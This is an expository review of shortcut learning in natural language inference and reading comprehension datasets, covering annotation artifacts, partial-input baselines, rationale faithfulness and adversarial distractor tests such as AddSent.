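# Shortcut learning in reading comprehension and inference datasets, and whether training on rationales reduces it

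## The tasks, the datasets and what counts as a shortcut

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine learning model learns a rule that gives right answers on a benchmark without doing the task the benchmark is meant to test. The rule works on the benchmark's usual test data but fails when the cue it relies on no longer predicts the right answer. Much of the evidence about shortcuts in language models comes from two tasks, natural language inference and reading comprehension. In the mid-2010s, researchers paid crowd workers, people who do short tasks online, to write hundreds of thousands of English examples of each. The problem persists in larger models. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted all the nouns from one of the inference datasets, and every system that answers directly, whatever its size, kept 36 to 72% of its above-chance performance. One proposed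 remedy is to train models to give reasons with their answers, but researchers dispute whether the reasons change how a model answers or merely accompany the answer.

### The two tasks

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels. Entailment means that the hypothesis is true given the premise, contradiction that it is false, and neutral that the premise leaves the matter open. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, reproduce this premise from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI): "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." It comes with three hypotheses:

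- Entailment: at least three people are on the dock.
- Neutral: the woman is supporting her family by selling the sticks.
- Contradiction: "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

The standard is what an ordinary reader would conclude, not what strictly follows by logic. Under strict logic, the last pair could be neutral, since someone can stand on a dock all afternoon trying to sell sticks and sell none.

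In reading comprehension, a model reads a passage and answers a question about it. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, in which every answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of words from the passage. One passage defines precipitation as a product of condensed water vapor that "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". To answer it, a reader has to understand that "under" indicates a cause here, not a place. Another question on the same passage asks for a main form of precipitation besides drizzle, rain, snow, sleet and hail. A reader can answer "graupel" without knowing what it is, because it is the only item in the passage's list that the question leaves out.

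### How crowd workers wrote the examples

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built SNLI, described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, using captions from an existing photo collection as premises. They showed workers a caption without its photo and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. Tying the sentences to one photo mostly removed doubt about whether they described the same thing. Without that link, a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic only if both mean the same boat. About 2,500 workers took part, and the corpus contains 570,152 pairs, split almost evenly among the three labels. For about a tenth of the pairs, including all the development and test data, four more workers each chose a label independently. At least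 three of the five labels agreed in 98% of these cases.

Workers were given the label first and then wrote a sentence to fit it. This order matters for shortcuts because a worker who has to write one definitely false caption after another will fall into easy habits, such as adding "not". Gururangan and colleagues use the term "annotation artifacts" for the resulting patterns, which predict the label without the intended reasoning. They suspect that the instructions introduced some of them. The worked example in the instructions turned "Two dogs are running through a field" into "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most characteristic of entailed hypotheses in SNLI. The extra round of labeling could not have caught the artifacts, because they skew the dataset as a whole without making any single pair wrong, so five people can still agree on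 every label.

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, a corpus of 433,000 pairs built by much the same procedure. Workers again wrote one hypothesis per label, but the premises come from ten genres, including telephone conversations, travel guides, government documents and fiction. The training data covers only five of these genres. Half of the test data, called "matched", comes from the same five, and the "mismatched" half comes from the other five. This split shows whether a model can handle only the kinds of text it trained on, but it does little to control for the habits of the hypothesis writers, who followed the same procedure in both halves.

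For SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues sampled 536 prominent Wikipedia articles. Workers, who were not given labels to write to, wrote up to five questions on each paragraph and highlighted the answers, which gave 107,785 question-answer pairs. To keep questions from echoing the passage, the designers asked workers to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting, but some questions still repeated its wording. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2022) includes a SQuAD question that a model can answer by matching words with the passage, or from the question's first word, much as "who" narrows the search to names of people. The survey also lists position bias, where a model can find the answer from its position in the passage.

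### Training and scoring

Developers usually build a model for these tasks in two stages. They first pre-train it on a large body of unlabeled text, for example by having it fill in missing words. They then fine-tune it by continuing the training on labeled examples from the dataset. In *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, Du, He and colleagues (2022) review shortcuts in models trained this way, mostly those with fewer than a billion parameters, such as BERT and its successor RoBERTa.

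The developers then score the model on held-out examples, which come from the same collection but weren't used in training. In SQuAD, the articles are divided at random, with 80% for training and 10% each for development and testing. For NLI, the score is held-out accuracy, the share of held-out examples that the model labels correctly. Random guessing would get about a third right.

Answer spans need a more forgiving measure, because two good answers can differ by a word or two. The F1 score treats the predicted span and the reference span as unordered collections of words, after dropping punctuation and articles. Precision *p* is the share of predicted words that appear in the reference, recall *r* is the share of reference words that appear in the prediction, and

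F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*).

Suppose a model answers "monsoon trough" and the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough". The scoring ignores "the", so the reference has four words. Precision is 2/2, recall is 2/4, and F1 is about 0.67, while the stricter exact-match measure gives zero. If a question has several reference answers, it gets the highest F1 among them, and the dataset's score is the average over questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues estimated human performance by scoring one worker's answers against the others' and got an F1 of 86.8% and an exact match of 77.0%. Most of the shortfall came from differences like the one in this example.

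### What a shortcut is, and why a held-out test misses it

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a rule that fits the training data and new data from the same source, but fails when the data changes in ways that leave the task the same. They distinguish shortcuts from overfitted rules, which fit only the training data, and from intended rules, which still work after such a change.

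Their toy example is a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. The network learned to use location. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the layout changed.

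The fresh pictures with the old layout could not have revealed this. Held-out accuracy estimates how often a rule is right on examples from the dataset's own source. If two rules give different answers on a fraction *d* of such examples, their accuracies can differ by at most *d*. When the cue and the right answer nearly always go together, *d* is tiny, and a bigger test set only measures the same tiny difference more exactly. Telling the rules apart requires examples on which they give different answers. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) surveyed 69 papers on weaknesses in inference and reading comprehension data in *Beyond Leaderboards*, and they also judge test data from the same source unsuitable for showing that models exploit a dataset's cues.

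Cues in language are weaker than the position of a moon, so held-out accuracy is slightly more informative here. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, got 91% on SNLI from a RoBERTa model that read both sentences, against 70% from one that saw only the hypothesis. The model that scored 91% is very unlikely to rely on cues in the hypothesis alone. It may still use those cues where they are strong and a better method elsewhere, or it may combine them with cues that involve both sentences, such as the number of words they share. Held-out accuracy cannot distinguish either strategy from competent inference.

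It is also not always obvious which rule is intended. For example, a model has to learn that a dog is an animal to do the task. The word "animal" is a shortcut only if the model answers "entailment" whenever it sees the word, regardless of the premise.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who say that models cheat on SNLI may mean that the dataset contains a cue, that a trained model uses the cue, or that the model cannot do the task without it. Writers on the subject often switch between these meanings without saying so.

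Whether a dataset contains a cue depends only on its examples. Researchers can look for one by counting how often a word appears with a given label, or by training a partial-input baseline, a model that never sees part of the input, and checking whether it beats chance.

To test whether a model uses the cue, an experimenter can change the right answer while leaving the cue in place and see which of the two the prediction follows. Srikanth and Rudinger did this by hand, using SNLI items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labeled correctly, and which therefore probably contained artifacts. They rewrote each premise so that a different label became correct. The hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" originally contradicted a premise set in a green field, and the new premise moved the girl and her ox to the Sahara. They then tested a RoBERTa model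 trained on ordinary SNLI. For five of the six possible changes of label, it gave the new correct answer 76 to 90% of the time, but when neutral became entailment it did so only 42% of the time. Each of these figures is based on just 50 items. "They don't", in the paper's title, is therefore a bit strong, and Srikanth and Rudinger acknowledge in the text that artifacts do produce models with exploitable tendencies.

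Schlegel and colleagues write that an above-chance partial-input baseline suggests that models learn to exploit the cues, whereas Srikanth and Rudinger accept it only as a warning sign. Their main point still holds, since a person who studied from examples with giveaways might still learn the task properly if they had the full examples. By contrast, Geirhos and colleagues recommend not crediting a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain the result. This is a sensible rule about the burden of proof, but it isn't evidence that a given model took the shortcut.

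The strongest claim is that a model cannot do the task without the cue, but this could refer to one trained model or to any model of the same design. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) presents a way to distinguish the two. It takes models that did badly on a challenge set, a test set that targets a suspected weakness, fine-tunes them on a few examples from that set and tests them again. If the gap closes and the original score holds, the training data was at fault. If neither score changes, the fault probably lies with the model. One set added the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" to hypotheses, to trip models that treat negation as a sign of contradiction. After fine-tuning on a hundred examples, ESIM, a neural inference model of the time, recovered over 90% of its loss on that set, but it barely improved on misspelled words. Its trouble with negation therefore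 came mostly from a gap in the training examples rather than an inability. Quick recovery can also be misleading. ESIM closed the whole gap on a numerical reasoning set after 100 examples, though its original score fell somewhat, but three simple rules get more than 80% of that set right, so it may just have learned a new shortcut.

### Rationales

A rationale is the reasons a model gives with its answer. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of human-written explanations and illustrates the main kinds with an SNLI pair. The premise describes a race dog running on a track, the hypothesis describes it running around "his yard", and the label is contradiction. An extractive rationale selects words from the input, perhaps "track" and "yard". A free-text rationale is a written explanation, in this case "A race track is not usually in someone's yard."

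The written version states the link that readers must infer from the selected words alone. For this reason, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, argue that extractive rationales necessarily fall short on inference tasks. Extraction suits tasks where part of the text is enough to determine the answer, such as classifying the sentiment of a review that calls a film horrendous.

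Models also differ in when they produce the rationale. An answer-first model outputs the label and then a rationale for it. The rationale comes too late to affect the answer, although learning to write rationales may have changed the parameters that produce both. A rationale-first model writes the rationale and then answers with the rationale as part of its input. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, trained both kinds on a version of SNLI with written explanations. In a pipeline, a second model receives only the rationale, so the answer has to depend on it. A pipeline can still use a shortcut. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that a model must implicitly select a label before it can write a rationale for one, and it could use a cue to do so. They contrast pipelines with self-rationalizing models, in which one model learns to output both the answer and the rationale.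 Most work on free-text rationales uses self-rationalizing models.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call a rationale plausible if it convinces a human reader and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A model might label the bamboo pair a contradiction because the hypothesis contains "not", and then write that a woman selling sticks would be taking money for them. The label is right and the rationale is plausible, but it is unfaithful because the model relied on the word "not". A human judge who gave the rationale a top score would be measuring only plausibility, since people cannot see how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Narang and colleagues (2020), who trained a large self-rationalizing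 model in *WT5?!*, warned that it might "just make up" a reasonable-sounding explanation.

Researchers hope that training a model to give reasons will lead it to base its answers on those reasons, because a cue such as "not" may reveal the label but doesn't provide the explanation. Camburu and colleagues accepted slightly lower accuracy from models that generate the rationale before the label, in return for more trust that a correct label came "for the right reasons".

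## Tests that hide part of the input

Researchers can test whether a dataset allows shortcuts by removing something the task requires and measuring how well a model does without it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the usual procedure. The researcher removes all but one part of the input from every training and test example, trains a new model from scratch on what remains, and evaluates it on the reduced test set. An NLI model that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than one that always gives the most common label. Any accuracy above that rate measures how well the hypotheses alone predict the labels.

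### Guessing the label from the hypothesis

Gururangan and colleagues ran this test on SNLI and MultiNLI with fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and adjacent word pairs. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on the matched half and 52.3% on the mismatched half, compared with 35.4% and 35.2% for the most common label. The similar scores on the two halves suggest that the cues have little to do with genre, as expected if they come from the workers' habits. Two other classifiers gave similar results.

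To find the words that gave labels away, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ *p*(word, label) / ( *p*(word) × *p*(label) ) ].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three labels are equally common and that a word occurs 1,000 times, 900 of them in contradictions and 50 under each of the other labels. Contradictions account for 0.9 of its uses, against 1/3 expected by chance, so its PMI with contradiction is the natural log of 2.7, or 0.99. Zero would mean no association, and the highest possible value here is log 3, or 1.10. A word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, also reaches that maximum, although a single use is no evidence of a pattern. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every word-label count. The common word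 then has 1,000 of its 1,300 uses in contradictions and a PMI of 0.84, while the word that occurred once has 101 of 301 and a PMI of about 0.01.

The top-ranked words show how workers wrote the hypotheses. For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones ("instrument" for a guitar, "outdoors" for a beach) and exact numbers with "some" or "at least". For neutral hypotheses, they added a plausible detail that the caption did not settle, using adjectives such as "tall" and "sad", superlatives such as "favorite", and reasons introduced by "because". For contradictions, they used "nobody", "no" and "never", but also "sleeping", which rules out nearly any activity, and "naked", which rules out any description of clothes. They also used "cat", probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

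The instructions given to workers may explain some of this. Their worked example included the entailed caption about animals outdoors and a neutral one in which puppies run "to catch a stick", and purpose clauses like this are typical of SNLI's neutral hypotheses. The match suggests that the example influenced what workers wrote, but nobody tested this by giving a second group a different example.

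No single word accounts for much of the 67%. None of the five words most characteristic of contradiction in SNLI appears in more than 3.2% of the contradicting hypotheses, so the classifier must be combining many small cues. Length is another cue. The median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), whereas 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Workers seem to have written many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the rest. A hypothesis-only model can use the shortness but not the overlap, because detecting overlap requires both sentences.

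### Easy and hard items

Gururangan and colleagues then tested three inference models that read both sentences. The models were strong for their time and had trained on the full, ordinary data. They compared the models' accuracy on easy test items, which fastText had labeled correctly, with their accuracy on hard ones, which it had labeled incorrectly.

| Model | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI matched, easy | MultiNLI matched, hard |
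|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 92.4% | 69.4% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 92.6% | 71.3% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 93.4% | 72.7% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

They concluded that such models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts", partly because most of the models' correct answers fell on easy items. This is weak evidence, because two thirds of SNLI's test items are easy, so two thirds of a perfect model's correct answers would also be on easy items.

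The gap in accuracy, almost 21 points for DIIN on SNLI, is better evidence, but it has two possible explanations that the split cannot distinguish. The model may rely on cues in the hypothesis and go wrong where those cues mislead. But a carelessly written contradiction is also easy for a reader who uses the premise, since a man playing a guitar is plainly not asleep, so a model that ignored every artifact might still find such items easier than the rest. DIIN was not simply following the same cues as fastText, because it would then have got every hard item wrong, and it got 72.7% of them right.

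Accuracy on the hard subset also counts only what a full-input model gains over the baseline. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a paper on automated judges of AI agents, recommends counting the losses as well. On SNLI, fastText missed 33% of items, and DIIN got 72.7% of those right, a gain of 24.0 points. DIIN missed 6.6% of the easy items, which fastText got right, for a loss of 4.4 points, less than a fifth of the gain.

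Deleting the easy items from the dataset would not remove the shortcut, because deleting every contradiction that contains "no" makes the word a sign of entailment or neutral instead.

### Datasets built in other ways

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a neural model that saw only the hypothesis on ten inference datasets. It beat the majority-class baseline on six and gave every item the majority label on the other four. The largest gains relative to the majority rate were on SNLI (69.0% against 34.3%) and MultiNLI (55.5% against 35.5% on the matched development set), the two datasets for which people were asked to write hypotheses.

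The problem can also arise when nobody writes the hypotheses to order. For SPR, one of the six, a program generated the hypotheses from templates, using linguists' annotations of who did what in a sentence. The hypothesis-only model scored 86.6% on it, against a majority rate of 65.4%. The best published result from a model that read both sentences was 80.6%.

The reasons for success differ between datasets. In SNLI, Poliak and colleagues found give-away words much like those above. "Nobody", for instance, occurred 52 times in the hypotheses they counted, always in a contradiction. In FN+, where a program had replaced words with supposed paraphrases, the clue was bad grammar. Among hypotheses that the model classified correctly, 88% of 50 entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 that were not entailed.

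Some hypotheses in SPR can be judged without the premise. For example, the statement that experts were sentient is true regardless of the premise, and the statement that a campaign was sentient is false. A model that gets these right has learned something about the world. Poliak and colleagues distinguish this knowledge from an artifact, which seems correct because it would still hold in another dataset. It becomes a shortcut only if the model keeps relying on it when a premise contradicts it. A high hypothesis-only score therefore does not show what kind of regularity produced it. Schlegel and colleagues make the same criticism of partial-input baselines in general.

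Classifiers that see only the hypothesis predict labels more accurately when language models, rather than crowd workers, wrote the hypotheses. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's workers had received and had them write new hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. They then trained BERT on the hypotheses alone. It reached 96% accuracy on GPT-4's data, 91% on Llama's and 86% on Mistral's, compared with 72% on the human-written originals. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of those it wrote for training.

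These habits look like exaggerated versions of the workers' own. A classifier trained on the workers' hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than on SNLI itself. The instructions influenced the wording here too. Their example of a contradiction has pets sitting on a couch, and "couch" signals contradiction in both Mistral's hypotheses and the workers'. As with SNLI, checking individual items would not have revealed these patterns. The researchers agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels in a sample of 300, slightly more than the 92.7% for SNLI, yet GPT-4's labels were the easiest to guess from the hypothesis alone.

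### Reading comprehension without the question or the passage

A model should need both the passage and the question to answer a comprehension item. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, hid each in turn on five popular benchmarks. They scrambled the hidden part instead of deleting it so that the models could run unchanged. For the passage-only test, they paired each passage and its answer with a random question. For the question-only test on datasets where the answer must come from the passage, they scattered the candidate answers among random words.

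On some benchmarks, models answered many questions correctly with part of the input hidden. The bAbI benchmark has 20 tasks made of short computer-generated stories, and a passage-only model got more than half the answers right on 14 of them. On one task it scored 60%, while the same type of model scored 39% when given the real question. In the Children's Book Test, a model reads 20 sentences of a story and fills in a word missing from the next. A memory network filled in missing verbs correctly 55.7% of the time without those 20 sentences and 52.5% of the time with them.

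That last comparison depends as much on the network as on the benchmark. When Kaushik and Lipton tried a stronger model on the missing names, it scored 74.9% with the story and 50.6% without it. A partial-input score that matches the full-input score can mean that the hidden part is unnecessary, or only that the model given the full input uses that part poorly.

On SQuAD, a model's F1 fell from 79.1% on the normal task to 14.8% without the question and 4.0% without the passage. Kaushik and Lipton called the dataset unusually carefully designed, but the scores only partly support that. The low question-only score comes largely from the format, because a question alone gives a model almost nothing to choose from when the answer can be any span of a passage. The test also could not detect the cues most likely to matter in SQuAD, such as words shared by the question and a passage sentence, because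 scrambling either part destroys the match.

Multiple-choice comprehension offers models more shortcuts, since the answer options are part of the input. According to *STARC* (2020), a RoBERTa model could guess nearly half the answers in RACE, a large set of exam questions, without the passage. Given only the options, it scored 40.0% on RACE and 34.7% on OneStopQA, whose wrong options follow a fixed design. Random guessing among four options would score 25%.

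### Multi-step questions, one paragraph at a time

An experimenter can also let the model read all the text but stop it from combining information from different paragraphs. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) does this with HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions are supposed to require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Each question comes with those two paragraphs and eight distractor paragraphs. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain Congolese nature reserve protects. The reader is supposed to learn from one paragraph that the animal is the bonobo and from another that people used to call it the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can find the answer there without reading about the reserve.

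Their BERT model read each paragraph separately, proposed an answer from it and estimated the probability that the paragraph contained no answer. The final answer came from the paragraph where that probability was lowest. The model could not combine information from two paragraphs, yet it got an F1 of 67.1%, not far below the 69.8% of the best system on the leaderboard.

People can do the same. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 questions of the bonobo type, in which one paragraph leads to the other. With all ten paragraphs the students scored 87.4% F1. A different group, who did not get the paragraph that was supposed to supply the first step, scored 82.1%. The researchers then sorted 100 such questions by hand:

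- 27 did require both steps.
- 35 had distractors too weak to hide the answer, usually because only one paragraph mentioned the right kind of thing.
- 26 contained more detail than anyone needed. If a company had a single founder, a reader can ignore the rest of the description of him.
- 8 were ordinary one-step questions.

The remaining four had faulty answers. When the researchers cut every question to five words, starting from the "who" or "what", the model's F1 fell only to 52.1%.

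If a model that reads only one paragraph at a time can answer the questions, they don't require two-step reasoning. The leading systems may still have used such reasoning, since they could read the paragraphs together. The one-paragraph model was close to chance on questions that required a real comparison, such as which of two writers was born first.

Min and colleagues also tried to repair the dataset by choosing distractors that the model rated likely to contain the answer. The model's F1 dropped to 46.8%. After they retrained it with distractors chosen the same way, its F1 rose to 60.1%, though it still didn't combine paragraphs. The first drop alone would have greatly overstated the repair's success.

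### Cues in the data and cues in use

A partial-input baseline can use only the cues, but a full-input model can also use the rest of the input. When Srikanth and Rudinger tested RoBERTa on rewritten premises, it often relied on the premise instead of the cues. To check that the rewriting had not introduced new give-away words, they also tested a bag-of-words classifier that read both sentences. It got only 16% of the rewritten SNLI items right, so RoBERTa must have used something beyond vocabulary.

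In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) took pairs that a full-input model had labeled entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with a random one from the same dataset. The new pair is almost always neutral, so a model that attends to the premise should change its answer. Twelve models fine-tuned on MultiNLI changed their answers 47% to 82% of the time, depending on the model.

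The strength of a partial-input cue did not predict how much models relied on it. On SQuAD 2.0, a later version that includes unanswerable questions, models trained on questions alone did far better than the trivial baseline. The set-up differs from Kaushik and Lipton's, so the scores are not comparable. Full-input models nevertheless changed their answers at least 97% of the time when the passage changed. Both SQuAD 2.0 and MultiNLI contained strong partial-input cues, but only the MultiNLI models relied on them much.

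The two studies can both be right about NLI. Srikanth and Rudinger's new premises still described the same girl and the same ox, whereas Elazar and colleagues' premises were unrelated to the hypothesis. A model might use the premise when it bears on the hypothesis and rely on cues when it doesn't. The swapping test's designers acknowledge that a model that judges entailment by counting shared words would still pass, because a random premise shares few words with the hypothesis. The test also does not work for SNLI, because two captions about "a man" often contradict each other. In a check of 50 swapped pairs, only 70% were neutral.

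A large language model may score well on partial input by using a skill the benchmark is meant to measure. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) asked 12 models to answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone. GPT-5 got 55.7% on a set of school science questions. The researchers then classified 180 pieces of written reasoning from three of the models. Some of it was shallow, as when a model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false options or tried to work out the missing question. When they tried to work out the question, their guess matched the real one in 83% of the cases they answered correctly and 9% of those they answered wrongly. This evidence depends on whether the written reasoning reflects how the models chose. Balepur and colleagues ran three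 checks on that and still treat it only as "soft evidence".

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turned the distinction into an auditing rule. It flags an item only if language models can answer it from the options alone but guess the question incorrectly. On this stricter count, 21% of the items in one of the 12 audited benchmarks contained shortcuts. GPT-5, which judged whether the guessed and actual questions matched, agreed with human annotators 82% of the time, while a judge that never flagged anything would have scored 64%. The rule probably still flags too much, because a model can fail to reconstruct a question and still legitimately choose the only option that states a true fact. Most of these benchmarks test knowledge or common sense without a passage, so the 21% is not an estimate for reading comprehension.

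### Why a low score does not clear a dataset

A dataset can contain a shortcut even when a model that sees only part of the input fails on it. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with a modified version of SNLI. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that the pair determined the label. A with B meant entailment, A with F contradiction and A with D neutral, and six more combinations followed the same plan. Each code word appears equally often with all three labels, so neither code word alone reveals the label. A model that sees both can score 100% while ignoring the rest of the text.

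Real data contains milder versions of this. Feng and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI hypotheses plus one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% with the hypothesis alone to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items the hypothesis-only model had missed. Given "The young boy is crying" and the single word "camera", the model correctly answered "contradiction", probably because children in front of cameras tend to smile in the training data. The dataset is not meant to test this association, even if it could be called knowledge of the world, and no hypothesis-only baseline could have found it.

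A baseline can also fail because the model is too weak. Poliak and colleagues' model failed on four datasets, including DPR, where the task is to decide which noun a pronoun refers to. DPR's hypotheses restate the whole premise with the pronoun filled in ("People raise dogs because dogs are obedient"), so they contain everything a reader needs. Yet the model, trained on a dataset of just 3,400 pairs, scored 49.95%, no better than chance.

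Scores on these tests also depend on whether the model was trained for the task or only prompted. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave a small language model only the answer options from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge with ten options per question. It got 23% right when prompted and 41% after fine-tuning on options from the same benchmark. They also examined GoldenSwag, a subset of the commonsense benchmark HellaSwag that other researchers had selected to make its answers harder to guess. Prompted models do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, as intended, but the fine-tuned model did better, scoring 93% compared with 87%. The selection had removed cues that prompted models could use but left many that a model could learn through fine-tuning.

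Recent papers still rely on weak evidence when they report that a dataset resists shortcuts. *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that models do much worse with the hypothesis alone than with both sentences, and concludes that the dataset has no hypothesis-only artifacts. But RoBERTa also does much worse on SNLI without the premise, even though SNLI has many such artifacts. The hypothesis-only score should be compared with the score from always predicting the majority class. Moreover, the models were trained on a different dataset, so they could detect only cues that the two datasets share. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a test of Southeast Asian cultural knowledge, reports hypothesis-only F1 scores of 21 to 29% for two language models, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, and takes this as a sign of robustness against simple artifacts. But a model that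 answered "neutral" whenever the premise was missing would score about that badly on any dataset, whether or not the hypotheses contained cues.

Comprehension benchmarks from 2026 tend to withhold the document from models that have not trained on the benchmark. In *MGAL* (2026), a test with long documents, the average accuracy of 12 language models fell from 73% to 31% without the document. *CL-bench* (2026), whose contexts contain material that experts chose because models were unlikely to know it, reports that GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of tasks without the context. These results are good evidence that the models were not answering from memory. Answer options can make such results harder to interpret, as in *EpiQAL* (2026), a set of epidemiology questions. Without the document, one large model fell from 90% to 4% on one part of the benchmark, but only from 64% to 35% on another, where the options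 carry partial information. On a third part, two models did no better with the document than without it, probably because they selected too many options when the input was long, which the scoring penalizes, rather than because they ignored the text.

Even the 0.9% applies only when the context is removed. A model that can't answer without the document could still, when given it, just pick the sentence that shares the most words with the question.

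## Tests that add a distracting sentence or paragraph

An experimenter can test whether a model just picks the sentence that shares the most words with the question by adding a sentence that shares many of those words but does not answer it. Jia and Liang (2017) did this with SQuAD in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. In one passage, John Elway leads the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. BiDAF, a strong model of the time, answered correctly. After Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", BiDAF answered "Jeff Dean".

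### Building a distractor sentence

Their main procedure, AddSent, has four steps. Their example starts from the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program alters the question, so that a statement answering the new version cannot contradict the right answer to the old one. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from a dictionary database, and names and numbers with words that occur in similar contexts. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
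2. The program picks a false answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types and chose one false answer for each. The real answer here is a proper noun of no more specific type, for which the false answer is "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the altered question and the false answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
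4. Five crowd workers each correct the sentence, and three others throw out any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the right answer.

AddSent then appends each surviving version *s* to the passage *p*, runs the model on all of them and keeps the worst result. A model's score on a question *q* is therefore

min over *s* of F1(model's answer to *q* given *p* + *s*, right answer),

averaged over all questions. If the program finds no word to change, or no version survives, the question stays as it was, which can only make the models look better.

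AddOneSent picks one of the approved sentences at random, instead of the one that gives the model its lowest score, so every model gets the same test. AddAny doesn't require the added text to be grammatical. It starts from ten random common words and changes them one at a time, trying 20 other common words and every word in the question, and keeps whichever lowers the model's expected F1 the most. The result is gibberish containing many of the question's words. This search can take thousands of queries per question and requires access to the model's probabilities as well as its answers.

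### How models and people did

On 1,000 SQuAD questions, AddSent cut the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4% to 36.4%. Jia and Liang ran AddAny on only four models, and it cut the average F1 of those four to 6.7%. All of these models are now outdated, and their scores don't indicate how current models would perform.

Human F1, based on a majority vote of three crowd workers, also fell under AddSent, by 13.1 points, from 92.6% to 79.5%. Under AddOneSent it fell by only 3.4 points. The AddOneSent comparison is fairer because AddSent kept the worst answer from up to five groups of workers, each shown a different version of the passage, which made careless mistakes more likely to count. If each group independently got 5% of questions wrong through carelessness, the chance that at least one of five groups would miss a given question is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, even with nothing added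 to the passage. On AddOneSent, the sixteen models averaged 46.6%, a fall of almost 29 points.

### Overstability

Jia and Liang describe the models' weakness as overstability, the reverse of the oversensitivity that adversarial examples usually expose in computer vision. There, an attacker changes an image too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier changes its answer. In the reading test, the change alters the meaning, but the model responds as if it had not. Asked where Tesla moved in 1880, an overstable model treats a sentence about Tadakatsu moving to Chicago in 1881 as if it were about Tesla.

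The reversal also makes the test harder to build, because people have to check the added sentences. A single word can change which answer is right, whereas faint noise cannot turn a picture of a dog into one of a cat. Jia and Liang inspected 100 of BiDAF's failures and found one in which the added sentence could count as an answer, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

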